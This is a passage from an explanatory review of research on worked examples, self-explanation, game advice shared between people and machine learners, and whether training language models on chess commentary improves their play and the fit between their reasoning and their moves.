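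Teachers can adjust worked examples to a learner's progress by fading, which means leaving more and more steps for the student to fill in, as in the last two rows of the table. Renkl and colleagues found that fading worked better than alternating complete examples with complete problems, at least on test problems similar to those in the lesson. In a geometry course, Salden and colleagues had a computer tutor estimate how well each student knew each theorem and remove steps accordingly. On a later test, these students did better than both students whose steps were removed on a fixed schedule and students who only practised with the tutor's help. Fading is a simple form of the scaffolding in cognitive apprenticeship, and like other scaffolding it seems to work best when a person or program checks what the learner already knows.

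Barbieri and colleagues found similar benefits whether students used examples to learn new material or to practise material they had already met. This fits the reversal if students who are still practising a school topic are usually far from mastering it.

### Students who explain to themselves

Two students can learn very different amounts from the same worked example. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) asked college students to talk aloud while they studied solved mechanics problems from a physics textbook. The students who solved problems better afterwards had explained more of the examples to themselves and had more often noticed when they didn't understand something.

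Their explanations often filled in the conditions for a step. The algebra example in the table gives no reason for subtracting 2x. A student might explain that x has to end up on only one side, and that subtracting 5x would also have worked but left a negative number of x's. The student now knows something about when to subtract that isn't in the printed lines. A follow-up analysis, *The Content of Self-Explanations*, found that explaining examples also helped students complete their understanding of the general principles.

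Matuschak notes that the experiment had only eight participants. The good students also spent longer on the examples. Renkl (1997) kept study time equal and still found that students who explained the principles behind the steps, or tried to predict the next step, did better than those who read passively. But the students who predicted steps also knew more to begin with. Able students may simply explain more, in which case telling other students to explain would not help them much.

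Experiments can avoid this problem by prompting only some students to explain. Bisra and colleagues (2018) pooled 69 effect sizes from such experiments and found an average advantage of 0.55 for prompted students. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks down their results by task. The advantage was 0.79 for studying text, 0.48 for solving problems and 0.36 for studying worked examples, though the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. The figure for worked examples comes from only eight studies.

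Some of the advantage may come from extra study time. The advantage averaged 0.72 in the 16 studies where prompted students took longer and 0.41 in the five where both groups took equally long. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, and most of the studies didn't report how long each group took.

### Do the two meta-analyses conflict?

Barbieri and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that worked examples helped less when students also had to explain them, and they suggest that prompts to explain may not be worth adding.

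The two meta-analyses use different comparisons. In the studies that Bisra and colleagues pooled, everyone does the same task, but only some people are prompted to explain it. Barbieri and colleagues measure the advantage of examples over other teaching, usually practice, and test whether it is larger or smaller when the examples come with prompts. The studies with prompts may differ from those without in many other ways, such as student age or lesson length.

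A hypothetical case shows how this could make helpful prompts look harmful. Suppose that, without prompts, examples beat practice by 0.6 in laboratories and 0.2 in classrooms, and that prompts add 0.2 to the benefit of examples in both settings. If all the studies with prompts took place in classrooms and all the others in laboratories, the average benefit of examples would be 0.4 with prompts and 0.6 without.

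Bisra and colleagues therefore have the better evidence on whether prompts help students who study the same examples. But in a lesson of fixed length, students who write explanations may get through fewer examples, and the loss could outweigh the gain. Their explanations may also be wrong. According to *Learning from examples via self explanations*, a chapter about the research on mechanics students, the benefit depends on how accurate and complete the explanations are.

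Prompts seem to be more useful when an example contains a mistake. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers and found a small overall advantage of 0.136 for such examples over correct examples or practice. The benefit was larger when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it. Students who aren't told why a solution is wrong may be unable to find out.

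### When the teacher explains

Early studies of self-explanation compared students who explained with students who had no explanation. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that this leaves it unclear whether students benefited from producing the explanation or from having it. If having it is enough, a teacher could save time by providing it.

Adding explanations to worked examples helps students only slightly on average. Wittwer and Renkl pooled 21 experiments that tested this. For these experiments, Lee and Anderson report an overall advantage of 0.16 standard deviations, which would put the average student who received explanations above about 56 percent of those who didn't. The advantage was 0.22 in mathematics, and 0.36 for understanding concepts as opposed to carrying out procedures. Students who received explanations did no better than those prompted to produce their own.

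Bisra and colleagues found an advantage of 0.35 for self-explanation over supplied explanations, but from only six studies, which weren't limited to worked examples. In one direct test, Hausmann and VanLehn asked some students to explain examples themselves and others to paraphrase explanations that were provided. The students who came up with their own explanations learned more.

Supplied explanations can also discourage students from thinking for themselves. Schworm and Renkl taught student teachers to design worked examples. Supplied explanations helped the student teachers who weren't asked to explain anything themselves, but hurt those who were asked, because they then gave fewer explanations of their own. Gerjets and colleagues found that students who received longer explanations of probability problems spent more time studying and felt they had learned more, but did no better on the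 test.

A teacher can limit these drawbacks by explaining only when students ask. Renkl added a help button to a set of probability examples. Students with the button did better on problems unlike those in the lesson, and those who knew least at the start used it most. A supplied explanation can give beginners something they may not know enough to produce themselves.

Lovett (1992) found that students who studied worked examples did better on transfer problems when they were also given the explanation, while students who solved the problems themselves did better when they explained their own solutions. Lovett suggested that students find it hard to combine their own solution with someone else's explanation, or their own explanation with someone else's solution.

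### Brief and long explanations

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, compared brief explanations by an expert with longer ones by language models. Participants were learning to choose tests that locate a fault in an electrical circuit. When any one of eight parts could be faulty, the best test splits them four and four, because either result rules out four. A test that separates one part from the other seven will probably rule out only one. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it was expected to provide. The even split scores 1, and the uneven one about 0.54.

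The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Of these, 40 learned only from practice with feedback, 62 also received explanations written by language models, and 42 also received the expert's explanations. The final test covered circuits, blocked water pipes and searching for a number in an ordered list, all of which reward the same strategy. The preplanned statistical tests showed no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks.

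The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on the first test problem. Among them, those given the expert's explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those given none, and they beat those given the models' explanations by almost as much. The models' explanations made no detectable difference. Yet language models acting as judges had rated explanations produced the same way above hand-written ones that had helped people in earlier experiments.

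This is weak evidence that shorter explanations are better. The researchers chose the subgroup after the planned tests had found nothing, which left fewer than 20 people per group on average. The explanations differed in author and content as well as length. The models were from early 2025, so newer ones might write better explanations. The stronger participants benefited most, although worked examples usually help weaker ones. These stronger participants were quick to grasp a new task but weren't experts in it, and the weaker ones may have been unable to apply even a short rule. The result is a better reason to distrust the judges, whose ratings didn't predict who would learn, than to prefer shorter explanations.

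### Explaining after students have compared cases

A teacher can also delay the explanation until students are ready for it. In *A Time for Telling* (1998), Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford had college students look for patterns in simplified data from psychology experiments before a lecture on the theory. These students later predicted the results of a new experiment better than students who had summarised a text before the same lecture, and better than students who had analysed the data twice but heard no lecture. The first group had already seen in the data which differences the theory needed to explain, so they learned more from the lecture.

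Lee and Anderson cite several later studies in which students learned more when they tried to invent a method before a teacher explained it than when they only received instruction and practice. But explaining late isn't always best. Over two sessions, Matlen and Klahr taught children to design fair experiments, in which only one thing changes at a time. Children who received direct instruction in both sessions learned more than those who received it in only one, whether that was the first or the second.

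Comparing cases also requires some knowledge. Rittle-Johnson and Star showed seventh-grade students two correct solutions to equations such as 3(x + 1) = 15. One can multiply out the bracket first, or divide both sides by 3 to get x + 1 = 5. Students who saw the two solutions side by side became better at solving equations and at choosing an efficient method than students who saw them on separate pages. In a later study, comparing solutions helped students who already used some algebra but harmed those who didn't. To a beginner, two solutions may just be two unfamiliar things to keep in mind.

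### What a better memory would change

Some of these effects should disappear for a student with unlimited working memory. The student could search for a solution and notice patterns at the same time, so practice would lose one of its main disadvantages. An explanation next to a diagram would work as well as one on it. Two unfamiliar solutions would be no harder to compare than two familiar ones, and the only drawback of a long explanation would be the time it takes to read.

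But this student would still be misled if every t test in the lesson was about rainfall. The examples would fit both the right rule and the wrong one, so even remembering them perfectly wouldn't show which was right. Varied stories and contrasting cases help because they rule out wrong rules, and giving the reason for a step helps because it explains when the step applies. Labelled subgoals probably help in both ways, since they leave less to remember and show what each group of steps is for.

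It is less clear whether the benefit of self-explanation depends on how human memory works. It does if self-explanation helps because people remember what they produce themselves. But it may instead help by supplying conditions that the example leaves out, which another source could supply equally well. Hausmann and VanLehn's result favours the first explanation, while Wittwer and Renkl's finding that supplied explanations did as well as prompts to self-explain is closer to the second.

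A language model can take in thousands of words at once, so findings about diagrams and divided attention are poor guides to writing its training texts. The findings on varied examples are more relevant, because even a model trained on written-out reasoning can learn the wrong rule if that rule and the right one both fit every example.

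## Can people and machines learn a game from another player's advice?

Learners usually discover that a rule is wrong by acting on it. In a video game, a player can do this in seconds, lose a life, and then warn the next player. Colas and colleagues gave the same messages from players to people and to a machine learner, making it possible to compare what each learned.

The researchers used ten games in which every object is a coloured square. Nobody tells the players what the colours do or how to win. In Preconditions, the player has to reach the gold squares, but touching a green square is fatal unless the player has already collected a white one. In Relational, players must push certain squares together to make new kinds. Other games, such as Aliens, are mostly about shooting and dodging. Each game has four levels, and players had 15 lives to complete them.

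The study's 120 participants were split into three groups of 40, and each person played five of the games. The first group had no help. In the second, each player read a message from someone in the first group who had either won the same game or run out of lives. In the third, players read messages that the machine had written after learning the games alone. The message stayed on the screen during play, and human writers earned a bonus if their reader did well. The machine played each game 20 times under each of the same three conditions.

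### How the machine uses a message

The machine learner keeps 20 candidate versions of the rules, each a small program that runs as a playable game. It is not a language model trained on advice. It checks each candidate by replaying its own past moves in that program and counting how often the same things happen as before. It plans by simulating short sequences of moves in the most likely candidate. Some of its goals bring it closer to winning, and others test a collision for which the candidates predict different outcomes.

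The machine uses a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, to interpret messages. It gives the model a description of each candidate's rules, with instructions to write advice for a future player, and calculates the probability that the model would write exactly the message received. Colas and colleagues call this a speaker model. The probability of any exact sentence is very low, but the machine only compares it across candidates. It can therefore use a new message as evidence without training on pairs of messages and games.

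Judging candidate sets of rules helps only if the right set is among them, and a game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible sets. So the language model also answers multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens when the player touches yellow, and its answers influence which rules the machine tries next. The researchers scored learning from 0 to 1, with higher scores for completing more levels with fewer lives. Without the multiple-choice step, the machine's score fell by 0.058, which was about two thirds of the benefit from advice, and was only 0.030 higher than without any advice.

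### What the advice was worth

Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the machine. The table shows how much each kind of advice added to the learning score compared with playing alone.

| Learner | Advice written by people | Advice written by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Machine | +0.04 | +0.09 |

Advice helped people least in games that depend on fast reactions, such as Aliens, Missile Command and Plaque Attack. A player can know what to shoot and still be too slow, much as beginners at stone knapping could know where to strike and still miss. But advice can still help in a fast game if the player also doesn't know what to do. In Avoid George, a hostile square turns the player's allies purple, and the player can turn them green again. The median person playing alone didn't complete a single level.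 Advice helped both people and the machine because the winning strategy is hard to guess.

### Useful messages and a false warning

Of the messages, 88 percent described how objects behave, 74 percent how to lose, and 64 percent how to win. Warnings about dangers were associated with 37 to 67 percent fewer deaths in four of the games. In the game Relational, players who were told about making new squares found the essential combinations 43 to 83 percent faster.

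Longer messages helped more, probably because they contained more rules. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, an earlier experiment with similar games, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) sorted almost 4,000 sentences of advice by type. Concrete statements about what objects do, or what the player should do, best predicted how far the next player got. General strategies helped somewhat less, and admissions of ignorance made no clear difference. Length had no further effect after accounting for sentence type. This evidence is correlational, and a language model did most of the sorting, agreeing with human coders about 79 percent of the time.

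The same analysis gives some support to the idea that an adviser's skill matters more when the reader doesn't know the rules. Players who had done well wrote more of the concrete statements that were associated with success. In the word game described earlier, where everyone already knew how to play, the best players' tips were no better than anyone else's.

About one message in nine in Colas and colleagues' study contained an error. One writer told the reader to "Push all the blue into the orange" when blue had to touch yellow. A message about the game Avoid George warned that green squares were dangerous, but they are harmless and the player has to keep some alive. The person and the machine that received this warning avoided green completely for their first three attempts, while other players touched it five times on average. This is only one message, but neither could discover that green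 was safe while avoiding it.

Language models can also mislead themselves in this way. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), models played unfamiliar text games several times and carried what they had learned from one attempt to the next. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, a system using Claude Opus 5 responded to one failed combination by writing itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

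### Why machine-written advice suited the machine

The machine learned significantly more from machine-written advice than from human advice. People also did slightly better with machine-written advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason is that the machine knew more about the games. To test this, Colas and colleagues had it work out the rules from records of human play and then write advice. The machine still learned much better from this advice than from the human players' own advice, with a learning score 0.21 higher. The researchers concluded that the human and machine writers differed in how they communicated rather than in what they knew.

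People wrote advice such as "take time to look for safe patterns" and "orange is like terminator". A human reader who knows The Terminator will expect orange to give chase. The machine can use words only as evidence about the rules. People are about equally likely to advise looking for safe patterns whatever the rules are, so that advice barely helps the machine choose between possible rules. People also described the combinations in Relational imprecisely and often left out things they had discovered in Plaque Attack.

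The test doesn't fully separate communication from knowledge, because the machine may have worked out more rules from the record of a game than the person who played it. The machine also had an advantage in reading its own advice, because the same language model, with the same instructions, wrote the messages and estimated how likely they were. Those instructions asked for one clear sentence per interaction, along with the ways to win and lose. Human advice might have worked better with a speaker model that allowed for jokes, analogies and omissions.

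### From manuals to current models

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes a program that used the official manual to help it play the strategy game Civilization II. The manual advises, for example, building cities on plains or grassland beside a river. From the results of simulated games, the program learned which sentences applied to the current situation and which words matched features of the map. It won over 65 percent of games against the game's built-in computer opponent, 34 percentage points more than a version without the manual.

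In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) used language models to extract advice from Atari game manuals. One model found the relevant passages, and another answered yes or no to questions such as whether a player who wants to win should hit a ghost. During reinforcement learning, the player gained five points for hitting an object if the answer was yes and lost five if it was no. With one standard learning method, the final score rose from −23 to −5 in Tennis and from 2 to 14 in Breakout. The system handled only collisions, and in most of the games the researchers had to supply the positions of the objects.

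*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a more recent approach that is closer to Colas and colleagues' machine. A language model translates written rules and records of play into a Python program, and a search algorithm uses the program to plan moves.

Colas and colleagues also tested LLaMA-3.1-70B as a player, with space to write notes and plans. With or without advice, it completed the first level in only three of the ten games. Its written reasoning showed that it had trouble working out rules, making plans and carrying them out, and advice can mainly help with working out rules. But this model dates from 2024, and newer ones play such games much better.

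Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, tested eight newer models on games from the same family, without advice from other players. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and could reread it on later turns. They solved between 11 and 65 percent of levels, compared with 75 percent for people, and most models first won a level about as quickly as people did. When the researchers switched the reasoning off, the best model's success rate fell from 65 to 18 percent.

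Current models can also use advice very well. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds, each with hidden rules and five stages of progress. GPT-6 Astra reached stage 2.21 on average when it played once without help, and 4.99 when it had a note of at most 300 characters from the world's designer. All six models in the study averaged at least 4.61 with the designer's notes, so LLaMA's failure to benefit is weak evidence of what language models can do now.

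These notes were better than most players' advice because the designer knew every rule, but several notes that stated all the rules didn't work until the designer reworded them. Extra explanation may also do little to help a model that can't plan well. In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026) gave small models a structured account of cause and effect in simple maze games. The account raised the win rate only slightly overall, though more clearly for the largest model. But all the models already had a description of the game in ordinary language, so the account may have added little new information.

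### Advice passed down a chain

A new player can pass on only part of what there is to know about a game. Tessler and colleagues tested whether this knowledge builds up as it passes from player to player. They arranged 80 people into ten chains of eight and gave each person two lives in each of ten games. The message box for advising the next player opened with the advice the current player had inherited, which they could edit, add to or delete.

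The first players in the chains completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each generation completed about 1.5 more than the last. In most games, the chains got as far as players who learned alone with unlimited lives, and needed about as many lives in total. Sometimes a player failed the first level after the previous player had won the whole game, but the chain often recovered with the next player. Players who did badly made fewer changes to the message, so good advice could still reach the next player. Spoken advice about flint wasn't preserved in this way, because each learner had to repeat it from memory.

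Colas and colleagues ran similar chains of ten machine learners. Performance improved across generations in all eight games that the first generation hadn't already mastered, but later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones in Plaque Attack and Relational. Plaque Attack has two workable strategies, destroying the attackers and winning back damaged bases. An accurate message that described only one could keep later players from trying the other. The setbacks in Relational had more to do with mistakes in play, since one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, even for a player who knows the rules.

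*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes an earlier result about chains of ideal learners. If each learner passes on everything it believes, including how sure it is, the chain does as well as one learner who has seen all the evidence. Real messages are too short for that, and Liu measured how this affects current models. In his chains, each of eight agents played one life and left a 300-character note for the next. For four of the six models, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life, and for the other two it did worse.

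Liu then changed one thing at a time to find where the knowledge was lost. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average progress, out of 5, over the last four lives in the ten worlds where its chains lost the most.

| What each player had from earlier lives | What the note's writer had read | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The records of every life so far | 3.47 |
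| The full records, with no note | – | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of playing every life | – | 4.24 |

The last two rows are nearly equal, so a new agent can use someone else's experience about as well as it uses its own. Shortening the records to a note a single time lost 0.82, and writing each note from the previous one lost another 1.82. Liu chose these worlds for their large losses, so they exaggerate the problem. Across all 56 worlds, the figures for the first two rows were 3.77 and 4.16, and a single agent with its full memory reached 4.41.

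Liu's explanation is that players write down only what they have worked out, and some rules take several lives to work out. Suppose a player notices a lamp blinking just before the game ends. Seeing this once doesn't establish a rule, so the player leaves it out of the note. The next player survives while the lamp stays dim, but doesn't know about the blinking and so has nothing to compare this with. The notes fit this account. When GPT-6.1 Sol's note stated a fact correctly, the next note kept it 89 percent of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 percent of the time.

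It is less clear why the human chains kept up with people learning alone. Tessler and colleagues let the writer revise the inherited note, but doing the same with GPT-6.1 Sol raised its result only from 1.65 to 1.98. The tasks also differed. Liu changed the layout for every life, so a player couldn't pass on a route, and many of his worlds take more than one life to understand. People might lose as much as the models do in such worlds, but Liu hasn't tested people.

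Liu recommends keeping the full record and letting each new writer consult it. Li and colleagues found some support for giving the record directly to the player. With the model Kimi K3, an agent that could read complete records of its earlier attempts averaged 48.0 out of 100, compared with 40.4 for one that wrote itself lessons after each attempt. With Claude Opus 5, the two methods scored almost the same, 48.2 with full records and 48.8 with lessons, perhaps because a stronger model draws better lessons from its attempts.

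## What does expert chess commentary teach people and language models?

Chess books and magazines usually print all the moves of a game, along with an expert's notes on some of them. A reader can replay the game from the moves alone, so the notes are useful only if they supply reasons that the reader couldn't easily work out.

### What a comment contains

A comment on a chess move typically points out a threat or a plan, compares the move with one the player rejected, and evaluates the position. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a language model trained to do both, and includes the example below. It is White's turn, and White has pawns on d4 and e3 and a bishop on f2. Black has a pawn on d5 and a knight on f6. QUEEN recommends moving White's queen to c2.

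| Part of the comment | QUEEN's explanation, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Plan | Put the queen on c2 and a rook on d1, then push the e-pawn to e4 to gain space. |
| Rejected move | Pushing the pawn to e4 immediately is worse. |
| Threat | After the pawns are exchanged on e4, Black's knight jumps to g4, attacks the bishop on f2 and captures it. |
| Evaluation | White is ahead by about 0.54 pawns after the queen move. Black is ahead by about 0.32 after the immediate push. |

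The comment leaves out most of the search that would justify it. In the recommended line, White also pushes to e4 two moves later and the same pawns are traded, so Black's knight could jump to g4 there too. QUEEN doesn't explain why the jump would no longer matter there. The comment also doesn't convey how a strong player would notice the jump, which depends on recognising patterns from earlier games.

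In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), Harini S I, Singh and colleagues measured how much a language model loses when it receives a chess program's judgement only in words. They connected a model with 14 billion weights to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that uses a neural network to evaluate positions and choose moves. One version of the model received a list in text of Leela's preferred moves, with their probabilities and evaluations. The other also received Leela's internal activity, converted into a form the language model could read. Both versions had the same training.

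The version with text alone could hardly predict which puzzles players would find interesting. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.08 with theirs, compared with 0.52 for the other version. Twelve skilled players also preferred the other version's commentary in 72 percent of 180 comparisons. The difference in their ratings was larger for strategic insight than for accuracy. Harini S I and colleagues call this loss "verbalization debt". But their text was a short summary in a fixed format, whereas a human annotator can choose what to mention, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good comment could convey.

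### What people learn from an expert's moves

Beginners can learn from an expert's moves by explaining them to themselves. In *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding* (de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt, 2007), 45 psychology students who had never played chess learned the rules, then studied how to checkmate a lone king with a king and a rook. This checkmate requires principles that aren't in the rules, such as shrinking the area open to the enemy king to force it to the edge of the board.

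Nobody told the students these principles. They studied ten of these endgames played by a program of grandmaster strength. One group only watched, and another predicted each of the program's moves. The third group also predicted each move, explained aloud why the program would make it, and explained any difference between the prediction and the actual move. All the students then played five such endgames against the program.

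The students who explained the moves did better than the other two groups, while predicting without explaining was no better than watching. According to de Bruin's thesis, *Fostering Expert Learning Strategies in Novices*, the explainers could take as long as they needed, so extra study time may account for some of their advantage. Talking about one's own progress doesn't seem to have the same benefit, since *Monitoring accuracy and self-regulation when learning to play a chess endgame* (de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt, 2005) found that asking novices to judge how well they were learning had no effect.

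These students had to produce their own commentary, and no group received commentary from an expert. Few studies directly compare annotated games with the same games without notes.

De Bruin's thesis also includes a survey of 81 young players who were or had been in the Dutch national training group. Their chess ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with hours of serious solitary study and 0.42 with hours of serious play. Solitary study included analysing games and reading chess books and magazines, so it probably involved a lot of commentary. But the survey doesn't separate commentary from the rest, and better players may simply study more.

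### Does commentary make a model play better?

Papers on chess and language models often do not distinguish three claims about training on commentary: that it improves a model's play, that it improves the model's explanations, and that it makes those explanations give the reasons that determined the move. A model could play well and explain its moves badly, or give an excellent explanation whose reasons did not affect its choice of move.

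In 2023, Feng and colleagues built ChessGPT by further training a language model on chess games and writing about chess. Because the training mixed the two, we can't tell what the writing contributed. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They trained models with 3 to 8 billion weights on about 19,000 puzzle positions, and a strong chess network scored each proposed move by the chance of winning after it. Training on these scores generally worked better than fine-tuning on the best moves, but accuracy levelled off at 25 to 30 percent, compared with 60 to 80 percent for human experts. The models considered moves in an orderly way but were poor at judging long-term consequences.

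The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 samples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. The models wrote fuller explanations but solved no more puzzles, and one solved fewer. Hwang and colleagues think the models knew too little chess to benefit. Before training, none of them could correctly write out the position reached after up to five moves. They may have been like the beginning stone knappers who heard about platforms they couldn't yet strike.

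A thousand examples may also have been too few. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used about 39,600. The engine Stockfish found the best line of play for each puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model, received this solution and hints such as the puzzle's theme, then wrote four to ten sentences of reasoning as if it were still looking for the answer. The researchers fine-tuned C1, a model with 4 billion weights, on these explanations.

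C1 solved almost none of the 900 test puzzles before training, 40.9 percent after fine-tuning on explanations, and 48.1 percent after reinforcement learning on other puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.8 percent without Stockfish's help. The number of explanations mattered a lot, since fine-tuning on 8,000 gave only about 20 percent accuracy. Every explanation ended with the correct move, and Tang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the moves alone, so their result doesn't show how much the prose added.

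Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) make a closer comparison in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. They fine-tuned copies of a model with 7 billion weights on different mixes of text, each 15 million tokens long, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 problems. The table shows the results after both stages. Move quality is the average rank of the model's legal moves, from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best.

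| Main addition to the training text | Moves that were legal | Move quality | Picked the best of 5 moves | Picked the worst of 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models' explanations of an engine's line | 71% | 0.54 | 35% | 54% |
| An engine's search, put into sentences by a program | 67% | 0.53 | 35% | 48% |
| The best move, with no explanation | 93% | 0.71 | 37% | 45% |
| The best sequence of 4 to 6 moves, with no explanation | 85% | 0.63 | 28% | 51% |

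Training on best moves worked best when the model had to find a move itself, but training on explanations worked better for recognising the worst of five moves. The comparison favours best moves because both training sets contain the same amount of text. A best move takes about four tokens and an explanation takes a paragraph, so the best-move set covers far more positions. The comparison is still useful to developers, since an engine can label as many positions as they want.

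Some of the prose also gave the model little to learn. After a small model trained on sentences about an engine's search, it could predict 71 percent of the tokens in new examples with near certainty, because the program that wrote the sentences reused the same phrases. For best moves, the figure was 29 percent. But small amounts of other text may help. When the researchers mixed the other datasets, including the prose, into the best-move training, the model picked the best move 41 percent of the time and the worst move 55 percent of the time.

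QUEEN is a much stronger player than either of these models. It has about 4 billion weights and combines a small language model with Leela's network, which already plays extremely well. Bhaskar and colleagues first taught the language model to use Leela's internal activity to answer questions about a position, such as where the pieces stood and what they could capture. They then fine-tuned it on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models.

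QUEEN then trained on its own explanations for seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN chose three promising moves in a position and explained the position each would lead to. Another language model combined these into one explanation of the original position, including why two of the moves were worse. Stockfish helped filter out bad lines, and QUEEN trained on the remaining 150,000 to 285,000 explanations.

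QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on the website Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 percent, though each estimated rating here comes from only 32 games.

Much of QUEEN's strength comes from Leela. After training on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations, the model avoided a mistake on the first move of 73.9 percent of puzzles, compared with 9.7 percent for a version without Leela's network. The later rounds added 915 rating points, but each round supplied better moves as well as explanations of them, and Bhaskar and colleagues report no version trained on the moves alone. They also replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's prose with explanations that a program assembled from engine analysis and stock phrases. The model trained on the program's explanations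 was rated 2115 after the first set and 2497 three rounds later, compared with 1782 and 2346 for the model trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's prose.

Text generated with an engine can therefore improve a model's play, but these experiments don't show that the explanations help beyond the moves they contain. The evidence for human commentary is weaker. Hwang and colleagues cite work in which Llama models fine-tuned on experts' rationales beat GPT-4 and Claude at choosing the better of two moves. But the Llama models had also been trained on that task, which could explain their advantage.

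### Does commentary improve the explanations?

Human commentary seems to help models write commentary if they have access to an engine. Harini S I and colleagues used human notes on individual moves and 1,900 games narrated on a YouTube channel. A language model that could read Leela's text summaries scored 0.15 for commentary before training and 0.40 after. A model trained the same way without an engine scored only 0.13. The researchers also used these scores as the reward during training, so the model may partly have learned what the scoring system rewards. The model also trained on five other chess tasks.

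Better play doesn't guarantee better explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade explanations from 1 to 5, including its own. QUEEN is a far stronger player than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both scored 3.51 for the soundness of the moves they discussed, and QUEEN scored lower for correct use of chess concepts, 2.76 to 3.61. Grading its own explanations may have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a weaker player than QUEEN, scored 3.30 for concepts.

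QUEEN's explanation of the queen move contains an error of this kind. It describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The training method has no good way to remove such errors. Stockfish can reject a bad move but can't check a written claim that a knight is undeveloped, and the model that combines the explanations is instructed not to add anything new, so an error can carry over into the next round.

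Giving the writer an engine's analysis doesn't prevent these mistakes either. In one of Dionisopoulos and colleagues' training examples, a language model wrongly wrote that a pawn move leaves Black with less material, even though it had been given the engine's line and evaluation. Human annotators might use such concepts more reliably, but none of these experiments compared human and engine-based commentary by training the same model on each.

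Training on commentary therefore makes a model's explanations more like an expert's, and using an engine improves the moves the explanations discuss, but neither ensures that the reasons given are correct.

### Does the explanation match the move?

There is little evidence that training on commentary makes a model's explanations match its play. The clearest improvement in this match came from training mostly on move sequences without explanations.

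Dionisopoulos and colleagues found this when they repeated their best-move and sequence training with 60 million tokens each. In a best-move example, the model is given a position and immediately answers with one move. In a sequence example, it writes the next four to six moves for both players and how much the evaluation changes. Both mixes also contained smaller amounts of the other datasets. During reinforcement learning, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the reward depended on the answer.

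| Result after reinforcement learning | Best moves | Sequences | Best moves, then sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were legal | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Move quality | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Picked the best of 5 moves | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Picked the worst of 5 moves | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| Reasoning quality, out of 10 (before reinforcement learning) | 2.2 (5.0) | 5.1 (4.9) | 4.8 (5.1) |

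Best-move training produced better moves than sequence training, but the model's reasoning often stopped matching its answer. In one example, the reasoning covers a king move to f2 and then vaguely discusses activating the rooks, but the model's answer is a move from b2 to b3 that the reasoning doesn't mention. The sequence model played almost as well, and its reasoning mostly continued to match its moves. Another language model assigned the reasoning scores in the table, which combine how well the reasoning matched the move with how effective and efficient the reasoning was.

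After reinforcement learning, the best-move model's reasoning was more accurate about the position, and 83 percent of the moves it mentioned were legal, up from 48 percent before. But the reasoning had lost its connection to the move the model chose.

A likely reason is that fine-tuning had taught this model to go straight from a position to a move. It could still do so after writing several sentences of reasoning, and the reward was the same whether or not it used that reasoning. Sequence training gives more practice in building on written text, because the fourth move makes sense only after the first three. Dionisopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest that the sequence model learned how positions change and what they are worth, while the best-move model may have been justifying a move it had already chosen. They didn't test this directly.

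Developers may be able to get both good play and explanations that match it. The model that trained on best moves and then on sequences played best and kept most of its reasoning quality, though it had twice as much fine-tuning text. This finding comes from only a few large runs with one base model. In the smaller runs without the extra datasets, overall reasoning quality fell sharply after either kind of training, to 2.1 for best moves and 2.4 for sequences.

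A match between reasoning and move also doesn't prove that the reasoning determined the move. The judge only checked whether the two were consistent, and its scores correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers. A model could choose a move first and then write a consistent justification. To detect this, researchers could alter the written reasoning, for example by making the recommended line lose a queen, and check whether the model's answer changes.

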